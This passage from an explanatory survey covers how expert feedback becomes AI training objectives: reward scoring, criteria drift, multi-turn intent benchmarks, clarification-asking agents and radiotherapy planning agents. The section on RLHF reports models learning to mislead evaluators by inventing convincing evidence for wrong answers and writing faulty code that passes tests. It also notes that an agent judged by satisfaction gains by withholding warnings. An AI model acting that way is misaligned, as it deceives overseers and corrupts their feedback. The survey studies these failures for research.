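The average ratings were similar for avoiding hazards, which a flat reward can express. Flat rewards could also have expressed the chopping order, but only through complicated code that GPT-4o nearly always got wrong. Giving the language model a more suitable form to write in therefore helped even where a flat reward could have worked.

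Qian and colleagues showed the judges only policies that had completed the task, so the percentages leave out rewards that failed to run or prevented the agent from finishing. The judges were also slightly stricter than the researchers' hand-written formula, by which 13 of the 14 hierarchical kitchen policies followed the chopping order as well as possible. Only 10 got full marks from every judge. Some judges may have misjudged a video or seen a fault that the formula did not measure.

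As with FLEX, the researchers supplied the specification. They also divided each task into subtasks and sorted the wishes into those about order and those about execution, whereas an expert's comments wouldn't be sorted that way.

### Scoring a reward before training

A clinic would rather find out that a reward function is wrong before training a model on it. The trajectory alignment coefficient makes this possible by checking whether a reward function ranks behaviours as a person does. A trajectory is a record of what happened in one run. Someone looks at pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each, and the reward function "picks" the one with the higher return. The coefficient is

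(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and Y₀ those that only the person does. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If the nurse compares ten pairs of lists and the reward agrees with her on seven, disagrees on two and has a tie on the last, the coefficient is 5 ÷ √(10 × 9), or about 0.53.

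In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The practitioners played the engineer, and one of the researchers played the expert, choosing the better landing in 148 pairs of clips. The practitioners could watch 15 of these pairs. They all saw the return that their current weights gave to each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient.

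Policies trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. They still needed an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 for the group without it.

The difference in landings is large but depends on very few people. The spread of the results implies that one of the five unaided practitioners succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never, so one more successful practitioner would have made the difference much smaller. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. A two-sided test would roughly double it.

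A high coefficient also shows agreement only on the comparisons someone has made. The driving reward in Muslimani's earlier paper puts single trips in the right order, so its coefficient on them is 1, but it rates a driver who sometimes crashes above a car that stays parked. The expert would have to compare policies as well as single trips to catch this.

Since tuning by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program find the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient:

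average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the score changes with differences. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a single comparison that contradicts the rest has limited influence, which is useful when people make mistakes.

This method, trained on the 148 comparisons, landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as well as the practitioners who saw the coefficient. The simulator's own reward function achieved a 100% landing rate. The gap was also large in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the researchers learned rewards from several people's ratings. Policies trained on these rewards averaged a return of about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for the built-in reward. Some of that gap may exist because people valued something other than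 the built-in score.

### Standards that change while people judge

When a study doesn't assign experts an intent, their approval of the result is an imperfect test of whether the model learned what they wanted, because their standards can depend on what the model has shown them.

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift while practitioners used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic tests of a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. It then writes several possible tests for each criterion while the user marks outputs as good or bad, and it keeps the tests that agree best with these marks. Even users who chose to grade before writing any criteria refined their criteria as they graded more. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

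This makes old approvals hard to interpret. EvalGen treats an output marked good as passing every criterion. Suppose the nurse approves twenty draft replies, and the twenty-first makes her realise that every reply should say when to call an ambulance. EvalGen would count her earlier approvals as evidence that those replies meet a standard she hadn't thought of yet.

Changes like hers are often improvements. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching specialists reviewed a chatbot's answers alongside an automated judge's scores. They found where the judge's rankings differed from their own and made their criteria more descriptive. The developers then revised the judge's prompt until its rankings were closer to people's.

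Other changes in people's criteria are harder to defend. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who rated chatbot answers over several rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria during the first two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They confused criteria with one another, and in one case valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* notes that language models also adapt their criteria to the outputs they evaluate, so replacing the expert with a model doesn't remove the problem.

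People may not notice when someone changes their judgement for them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response labelled as their choice. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of these trials. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate."

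The participants were online workers judging unfamiliar text, and they couldn't see the two responses side by side when they explained their choice. A nurse would probably notice if someone swapped two replies to her own patients. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it without spotting the swap. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. It also suggests that if an agent summarising earlier feedback wrongly tells an expert that she preferred version B, she may accept this and start explaining why B is better. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about people's choices influenced their later ones.

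Mistakes of this kind can be hard to detect in training data. When Wu reversed 10% of the preferences used to train a reward model, its accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of preferences with the narrowest margins left the model able to learn almost nothing, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins did much less damage. Experts are also most likely to be unsure about close calls.

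### Approval of wrong answers

An expert whose standards never change can still approve something false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's judgements as the proxy grader. They tested it on questions about long stories and on programming problems, both of which had answers they could check. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, as a substitute for human approval.

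Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task | Change in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
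| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

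In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on whether this training was typical. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The target model saw only the beginning of each story, which wasn't enough to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Since it couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by sounding correct. Around a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

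Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, the newer language model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They had the computing resources to rerun only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the study with people. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

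The original team defends the setup in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the online forum version of the critics' article. They point out that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that real evaluators often have no time to read a long source either.

The criticism is convincing for normal RLHF, since a competent developer would give the model the text it has to answer questions about. The results with people still matter, because they show what can happen when a model trains on the approval of a judge that can't check the facts. An expert can easily end up in that position. If the clinic's nurse approves draft replies without opening the patients' records, she rewards replies that sound right, and an agent that learns from her approvals isn't rewarded for getting the dosage right.

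Accuracy and approval can also diverge without any training. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, two told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

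About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the version without instructions. The quality of the final emails, as graded by another language model, did not differ significantly.

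The accuracy figures come from separate tests, and policy opinions have no correct answers, so the participants were not simply penalising correct answers. They may have disliked the tone. But an agent that refines a model sometimes has to tell an expert that her request conflicts with an earlier one or would make the model worse on other cases. An agent judged by her satisfaction does better if it withholds these warnings.

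### Making approval a better test

One remedy is to use held-out cases, which the agent doesn't see while it makes a change. A held-out case with a phone but no laptop would have exposed the coffee robot's missing feature. These cases have to distinguish between explanations that fit the earlier cases equally well, so a random sample of similar cases may not be enough. Their answers should also come from people with enough time and information to be right. Wen and colleagues could tell that the hurried evaluators were wrong about the story questions because several readers without a time limit had agreed on the answers.

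Held-out cases can also help show whether a revised standard is better or only a reaction to a few odd outputs. After the nurse revises her criteria, the agent can apply the old and new versions to replies she has never seen, and show her the ones where the two give different results. If she agrees with the new criteria on those replies too, the revision probably reflects something she cares about in general.

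Another source of bias is that an expert who has spent an hour explaining a problem may want the new version to be better, or assume that it is. Blind comparison removes this influence by hiding which version is which and varying the order. It doesn't protect her from a persuasive error, though, since the people who approved wrong answers about the stories were also blind to the source. She still needs access to the facts, such as the patient's record beside each reply. Showing her some pairs twice would show how consistent her choices are, and Wu recommends such checks, as well as asking people how confident they are.

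Wu also suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. This is compatible with the finding that nobody can complete the list in advance, because an expert can write down provisional criteria, revise them as she goes, and then return to her earlier grades. EvalGen lets users go back and change a grade. An agent could also pick out the old approvals that a new criterion puts in doubt, so that the nurse would reread only those of the twenty replies that don't mention an ambulance. If the agent kept the old grade and its date next to the new one, it could treat the change as a change of mind rather than as conflicting evidence about the same wish.

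Sometimes the expert can't judge well until the consequences are known. In *RLHS* (2025), people took a chatbot's advice on whether to buy a product, rated their satisfaction, and rated it again after learning more about how the decision turned out. With a model trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. A model trained on feedback that accounted for simulated consequences scored 3.71 on the later rating, and its users also made objectively better purchases. The equivalent at the clinic would be to show the nurse a ranked list again two weeks later, along with what happened to the patients at the bottom.

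## Benchmarks of intent lost or outdated in long conversations

By the time the nurse sees an old list again, she may have made a dozen more requests and withdrawn several of them. An agent that reads the whole conversation has to work out which requests still apply. To test this, researchers choose a task with a known answer and write a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements until only the original task's requirements remain. The task's original grader can then mark the agent's final answer.

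These benchmarks grade answers and tool actions, such as a database query or a booking. None involves retraining a model in response to the user's requests, so they test whether an agent can follow those requests but not whether it can turn them into a good objective.

### A small sequence of edits

IntentFlux, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for *When Users Change Their Minds*, treats a request as a set of goals. Each edit adds a goal, deletes one or replaces one. Suppose the original task is to list the clinic's unanswered messages that are over 48 hours old, oldest first. Message A has waited 30 hours, B 50, C 60 and D 72, and C is a prescription renewal, so the right answer is D, C, B. The conversation might get there like this:

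| Edit | Requirements in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| Opening request | Unanswered; over 24 hours old |
| Add "no prescription renewals" | Unanswered; over 24 hours old; no renewals |
| Replace 24 hours with 48 | Unanswered; over 48 hours old; no renewals |
| Add "oldest first" | Unanswered; over 48 hours old; no renewals; oldest first |
| Delete "no prescription renewals" | Unanswered; over 48 hours old; oldest first |

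An agent that still used the 24-hour limit would answer D, C, B, A, and one that still left out renewals would answer D, B. The grader would mark both wrong. But if C were an ordinary question, an agent could still leave out renewals and get full marks. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade.

After the last edit, the simulated user asks for the final answer without repeating the requirements. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, wrote the user's messages, and 96 of 100 sampled messages expressed the intended edit correctly.

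### Eight models and a control

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, tool use, table captions, and summaries. The "few edits" conversations allowed one outdated value per goal and one withdrawn requirement, and the "many edits" conversations allowed up to five of each. The table shows how often the final answer got full marks.

| Model | Request given directly | Few edits | Many edits |
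|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 23% |

Scores are only about 60% even for direct requests, largely because captions and summaries rarely earn full marks. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of the 42 caption and summary tasks in either condition. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 when it got the request directly and 33 after many edits.

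More edits also make a conversation longer, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control on Qwen3.5-122B with the same number of turns but no revisions. The model's average score, counting partial credit, was 0.778 when it got the request directly, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 with revisions. Length alone explains little of the loss, except in mathematics, where the model scored 0.667 both in the control and with revisions, compared with 0.952 for direct requests.

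However, the control gave every requirement in the first message, while the revised conversations revealed them gradually. The gap between 0.734 and 0.469 therefore includes the effects of both gradual disclosure and outdated requests.

### Instructions revealed piecemeal

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models in conversations where the user reveals a request gradually but never changes it. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The simulated user reveals one fact per message and may mention the melting last. A model that answers before then would say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

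Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower in these conversations than with the full instruction. When given the same fragments as a list in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was still about 30 points when they removed the deliberate randomness from the models' output. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow an expert's comments, as the agent might fail if the same conversation were repeated.

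The models tended to give complete answers too soon, guessing at missing details, and then to rely on those answers even after the user had supplied the details. They also gave the most weight to the beginning and end of the conversation. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

### Revisions, new tasks and rejected proposals

Newer models lose less when a conversation contains only a few changes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested three kinds of change: revealing a detail, revising one, and switching to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking it. GPT-5.5's accuracy depended on which kind occurred, with two of each:

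| Changes in the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details revised | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Two revisions lowered scores by at most four points, which is little more than noise with 50 to 200 tasks per column. Switching tasks lowered scores more in mathematics and database queries, partly because models lost track of what the user wanted. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the current request in mathematics problems, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches.

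*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also includes proposals that the user rejects. In one of its 414 tasks, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The user suggests two bags instead, then either drops the idea, so the total cost stays $300, or adopts it, so the total cost becomes $150. In another version, the user only asks questions about the number of bags and changes nothing.

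Eight models averaged 91.7% when they got the whole task in one message and 55.4% when they got it in pieces. The average fell to 51.0% with the questions, 49.9% with an accepted change and 47.4% with a rejected one. Most of the loss came from giving the task in pieces, but merely mentioning an idea and rejecting it also lowered the average.

Chen and colleagues then looked for outdated content in answers that had become wrong. After a user rejected a proposal, 60% of the new errors contained the rejected proposal, and after an accepted change, 31% contained the old value. In one case, a user considered raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and decided against it, but GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90. The automatic check also counted values that an answer only mentioned in its explanation, so the percentages may overstate how often outdated content caused the error.

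The newest models generally lost less accuracy after a rejected proposal. Across all four kinds of task, a rejection lowered accuracy by about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Accepted changes could still lower accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99% of the programming tasks in plain piecemeal conversations, but only 44% after the user adopted a new name for the function it had to write.

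Piecemeal disclosure still hurt these models in mathematics, where Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 65%. The overall loss is harder to trust, because something in the test other than the models' ability probably limits the database and tool-call scores. Five models of very different strength each solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in the piecemeal conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, did best at tool calls.

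The simulated user is also unrealistic because it is instructed to ignore the model's earlier answers, whereas a nurse who saw a wrong list halfway through would say so. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, which always end with enough information to solve the task. But an expert's objections could also correct the model.

Other recent results suggest that the problem has shrunk for some models. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, although the grader could not see earlier tool results and may have misjudged answers that reused them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Most still did worse in conversation, but at least one model kept nearly all its performance.

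The small effect of two revisions on GPT-5.5 is compatible with the large losses in IntentFlux, where conversations contain more edits as well as withdrawn requirements, and the damage seems to accumulate. In a separate test on four models, Chen and colleagues found that four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, while four clarifying exchanges lowered it by 8. An agent that works with one expert for months would have far more outdated requests in its history.

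### Summaries and lists of live requirements

A common way to handle a long history is to summarise it. On IntentFlux conversations of medium difficulty, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.354 with a running summary, 0.392 with another method of compressing the history, and 0.367 with neither. A summary can preserve both the 24-hour and 48-hour limits, leaving the model to choose between them. It can also preserve a conclusion that depended on the old limit, such as that message A is overdue.

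Zhang and colleagues propose a fix called StateForge, which keeps an explicit list of the user's current requirements. After each message, a language model updates the list, removing withdrawn requirements and any conclusions based on them. The list then goes into the prompt just before the user's latest message. StateForge raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Using a perfect list supplied by the researchers instead raised it to 0.549.

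The improvement may come from reminding the model rather than from the list's structure. In a separate run, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap of the conversation that used as much computation scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A list still has a practical advantage for experts, because the nurse could read it and cross out a request she had dropped.

Even with the perfect list, the model scored far below the 0.778 it got on direct requests. The old conversation was still in the prompt and evidently still interfered. Without the conversation, a perfect list would be the same as a direct request, so an agent could try passing its list to a fresh copy of the model. But that copy would lose anything missing from the list, including the context needed to understand a remark like "much better today".

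Recaps had similar effects in other tests. When Laban and colleagues had the user restate everything at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 93% when given the full instruction at the start. Restating the exact current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's database accuracy after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below 80%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B in simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. Its partial-credit score was 0.697 when the user made a direct request, 0.594 when the user revised the request along the way, and 0.720 when the user revised it but summed up the final request before the end. A benchmark in which the user gives such a summary can therefore fail to detect stale intent at all. An expert can use the same effect by ending a long session with a short statement of what she now wants.

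Models can learn some of this skill through training. Chen and colleagues used a frozen copy of each model as its teacher. The copy received only the final, complete request, while the model in training received the whole conversation and learned to match the copy's predictions. Across four open models, accuracy rose from 40% to 51%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers reached 47%, and did about as well as the prediction-matching method after rejected proposals.

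### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with these results. They found that models move away from the user's goal only up to a point. At each turn, they compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on the goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. They fitted the equation

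change in D at the next turn = a + b × D

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, so it settles around −a/b. For example, it would settle around 20 if a = 10 and b = −0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. The measurements did not keep growing, but the fit is weak evidence that anything actively pulls the model back. Random fluctuation can also make b negative, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one.

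Dongre and colleagues hold the goal fixed and measure the tested model's distance from another model, whereas IntentFlux changes the request and checks the answer. The same behaviour can therefore count as success in one benchmark and failure in the other. In one of Dongre and colleagues' tasks, the model must write three formal bullet points while the user presses for a more conversational style, and a model that gives in is counted as having drifted. In IntentFlux, following the user's latest request is usually correct.

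Divergence can also be stable when the answers are consistently wrong. The clinic's agent, for example, would behave perfectly steadily if it wrongly used the 24-hour limit every day. Reminders do help across these results, as long as whoever writes them knows what the user currently wants.

### How often agents ask, and what they gain

An agent that is unsure can ask, as the clinic's agent did about the two-day limit, but many models don't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answered it directly in normal use. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

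*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed important details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete, then let the agents question a simulated user who knew the details. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task in one tool-use set within three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions without asking and 78% when it could ask.

Models varied widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its trials on the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on a set of software repairs. On those repairs, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of trials, and its success rate stayed at 79%, although it had solved 96% of the complete tasks.

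Asking more questions did not always improve performance. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the user was waiting to help, and 124 when Pu and colleagues told it the user was a busy executive. With the 124 questions, it still achieved about two-thirds of the gain in partial credit. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions.

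Vague wording could be harder for an agent to handle than missing information. An agent may notice that a file name is missing, but if the request says "the file", it may confidently pick the wrong one. The nurse's phrase "old messages" carries the same risk because it sounds specific enough to act on.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents in a way that penalises both silence and excessive questioning. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, recall is the share of gaps it asks about, and the score is

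Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent asks ten questions and three of them uncover three of the task's four gaps, its precision is 0.3, its recall 0.75 and its score 0.43. If it found the same three gaps with five questions, it would score 0.67. Training a mid-sized model with a reward based on this score improved its questions and its task success, including on kinds of task it had not trained on.

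In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompting alone worked less well. Prompted models either asked every time or asked questions too vague to be useful. The paper's training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This requires having the correct answer in advance, and an agent working for a real expert doesn't have it.

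Missing information also helps agents less the later they receive it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents incomplete tool-use tasks and supplied the missing information partway through. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never received it, 78% if they received it after 10% of the work, and 50% if they received it after 30%. After 70%, receiving it no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway through the work. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

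GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions when it could choose whether to ask during office tasks, on average 43% of the way through. Under the same conditions, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through. Both points are late for questions about the goal. A late question would probably waste more work when the task includes retraining a model, so the clinic's agent should ask the nurse what she wants before it starts a training run.

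### Questions with fixed choices

Experts may struggle to answer an open question about a system they don't understand. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) break a large request into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know." The agent summarises the answers and uses them to revise the remaining questions.

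The test used documents that specify what a website should do. A language model played a non-expert who had a detailed website in mind but opened with a single sentence, such as one saying they wanted to build a recipe-sharing platform. The score is the share of the hidden requirements that appeared in the finished document.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
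|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

With Claude and Gemini, free conversation gave worse results than no conversation, which fits the findings on piecemeal instructions. The tree gave the best results with all three models, though by very different amounts. The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is Gemini's gain with the tree over free conversation. Compared with no conversation, the tree improved Gemini's results by 19% and Claude's by less than 4%.

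In the only human test, one hired non-expert worked through ten cases using requirements the researchers supplied. The document matched those requirements better as the person answered more questions. It isn't clear how the method would work for someone still deciding what they wanted.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a question-asking model using only the simulated user's reactions as the reward, with a penalty for each "don't care" reaction. Its average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, and reached 0.559 when the reward also included an expert evaluation of the document. In longer training, the penalty could be a poor proxy for question quality, because an agent can avoid it by asking only safe, obvious questions.

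Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated answers can amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer influences what the agent asks next. If the clinic's agent began with a tree of questions about ranking, the nurse could answer them all honestly and never get to say that her problem was with the screen.

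## Medical studies: doctors' comments turned into radiotherapy objectives

Conversation benchmarks grade an agent's answers, whereas radiotherapy routinely requires someone to turn a doctor's comments into an objective. Before treatment, a doctor reviews a plan showing how much radiation each part of the patient's body would receive and points out what is wrong with it. A planner, usually a dosimetrist or medical physicist, then does what an engineer does in other fields, translating the comments into numbers for an optimiser and returning with a new plan. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) notes that these rounds can take several days.

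Radiotherapy is easier than the clinic's ranking problem in one respect. The doctor's comment changes a single patient's plan, so an agent only has to work out what the doctor wants for that patient.

### What the planner adjusts

The target is the tissue that needs treatment, and target coverage is how much of it receives the prescribed dose. One measure of coverage is D95, the dose that at least 95% of the target receives. If the prescription is 30 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) and D95 is 28.5 Gy, more than 5% of the target gets less than the prescribed dose. Nearby healthy organs, such as the eyes and salivary glands, have limits on their average or highest dose.

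The conformity index measures how tightly the high-dose region fits the target. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, define it as

conformity index = volume that receives the prescribed dose ÷ volume of the target

If 12 cm³ of tissue receives the full dose and the target is 10 cm³, the index is 1.2. Values near 1 are best, but only if the full dose also covers the target well, because a full-dose region of 10 cm³ that missed the target would also score 1.

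These aims compete, since a target often touches an organ that needs protection. A typical optimiser minimises a sum of penalties such as w × (dose − limit)², and the planner chooses the limits and the weights w. A squared penalty is tiny just above the limit, so planners usually enter a lower dose than the one they hope to reach, and the limit they enter may differ from the one the doctor gave. When Yang and colleagues left this kind of knowledge out of the instructions for an agent based on GPT-4.1, the median dose to the larynx averaged 36.2 Gy, compared with 29.4 Gy when they included it.

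Doctors don't always give numbers. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration using a multimodal TPS-integrated compound AI* contrasts an explicit limit on the dose to a parotid gland, a large salivary gland, with the instruction "prioritize xerostomia reduction" (xerostomia is dry mouth). To follow that instruction, the planner has to know which glands matter and decide how much to compromise the plan's other goals to protect them.

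### From speech to a new plan

Jafar, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like AI-based auto-field-in-field whole-brain radiotherapy treatment planning*, built a system that takes spoken comments. It plans whole-brain radiotherapy, a treatment for cancer that has spread to the brain, in which two beams enter from opposite sides of the head. Planning software adds smaller beams, or subfields, to even out the dose. A neural network predicts suitable settings from the patient's anatomy, and the software produces a first plan. If the user wants changes, the system takes four steps:

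1. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the spoken comment.
2. GPT-4o, guided by examples in its prompt, converts the text into a structured instruction.
3. The system turns the instruction into numerical objectives. A request for better coverage, for example, becomes an increase of at least 5% in D95 or a similar measure.
4. A local search tries settings close to the original ones. It first varies the priority of target coverage, which can be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and if necessary also the number of subfields, from one to three. It keeps the plan that comes closest to the objectives, or returns to the first plan if none is satisfactory.

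The user confirms the system's interpretation before the search begins. One of the examples in GPT-4o's prompt is the comment "The target coverage is poor," which becomes

```
{ "target_coverage": "bad", "OAR_dose": "unchanged" }
```

where OAR stands for organs at risk. The instruction keeps the subject of the complaint and the direction of the change. It has no place for how poor the coverage is, which part of the brain is short of dose, or how much extra dose to the eyes the doctor would accept in return. It also adds a wish, because the speaker said nothing about organs. Holding their dose steady is a sensible default, but better coverage often costs some organ dose, and a doctor who is worried about coverage might gladly pay it. The 5% is the researchers' number and applies whether the doctor wants a small improvement or a large one.

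A later, more detailed example specifies each eye, the measure to lower and the minimum improvement, although it still turns "a bit too high" into a reduction of at least 5%.

The system accepts more specific requests than its search can directly act on. Jafar and colleagues suggest that a doctor could ask it to "reduce hotspots in the parietal region," meaning spots with too much dose in one part of the brain. Neither of the settings the search can change refers to a location, so it could meet this request only if a general change happened to reduce those hotspots.

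### Two spoken comments

Jafar and colleagues trained the network on 55 patients and tested it on 15 others. A medical physicist accepted 11 of the 15 plans as they were and three with minor edits, and rejected one because of hot spots and a high dose to the lenses of the eyes. These ratings are for the first plans, before anyone had commented on them.

The conversation part of the study presents two cases. In one, the speaker wanted better coverage and said the rest seemed fine. In the other, the speaker wanted less dose to both eyes and was happy with the coverage.

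| Dose in Gy | Coverage request: before | After | Eye request: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, D95 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| Right eye, average | 6.8 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
| Left eye, average | 5.9 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 15.6 |
| Right lens, average | 4.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Left lens, average | 4.0 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 3.9 |

The first revision brought coverage up to the prescribed 30 Gy with almost no downside. The second cut the dose to the eyes by about a fifth, but D95 fell by 0.8 Gy even though the instruction was to leave it unchanged. D95 stayed above 30 Gy, so many doctors would probably be pleased with the trade-off.

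In the January preprint, Jafar and colleagues identify the speaker in both cases as a medical physicist. A physicist already thinks in terms of average doses and coverage, so these comments were unusually easy to convert. The study reports no success rate for a larger set of comments, and neither case involves a vague request or one the software can't fulfil. If the search fails, the doctor gets the first plan back, whereas a human planner could explain which organ prevented the change.

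### One request for every plan

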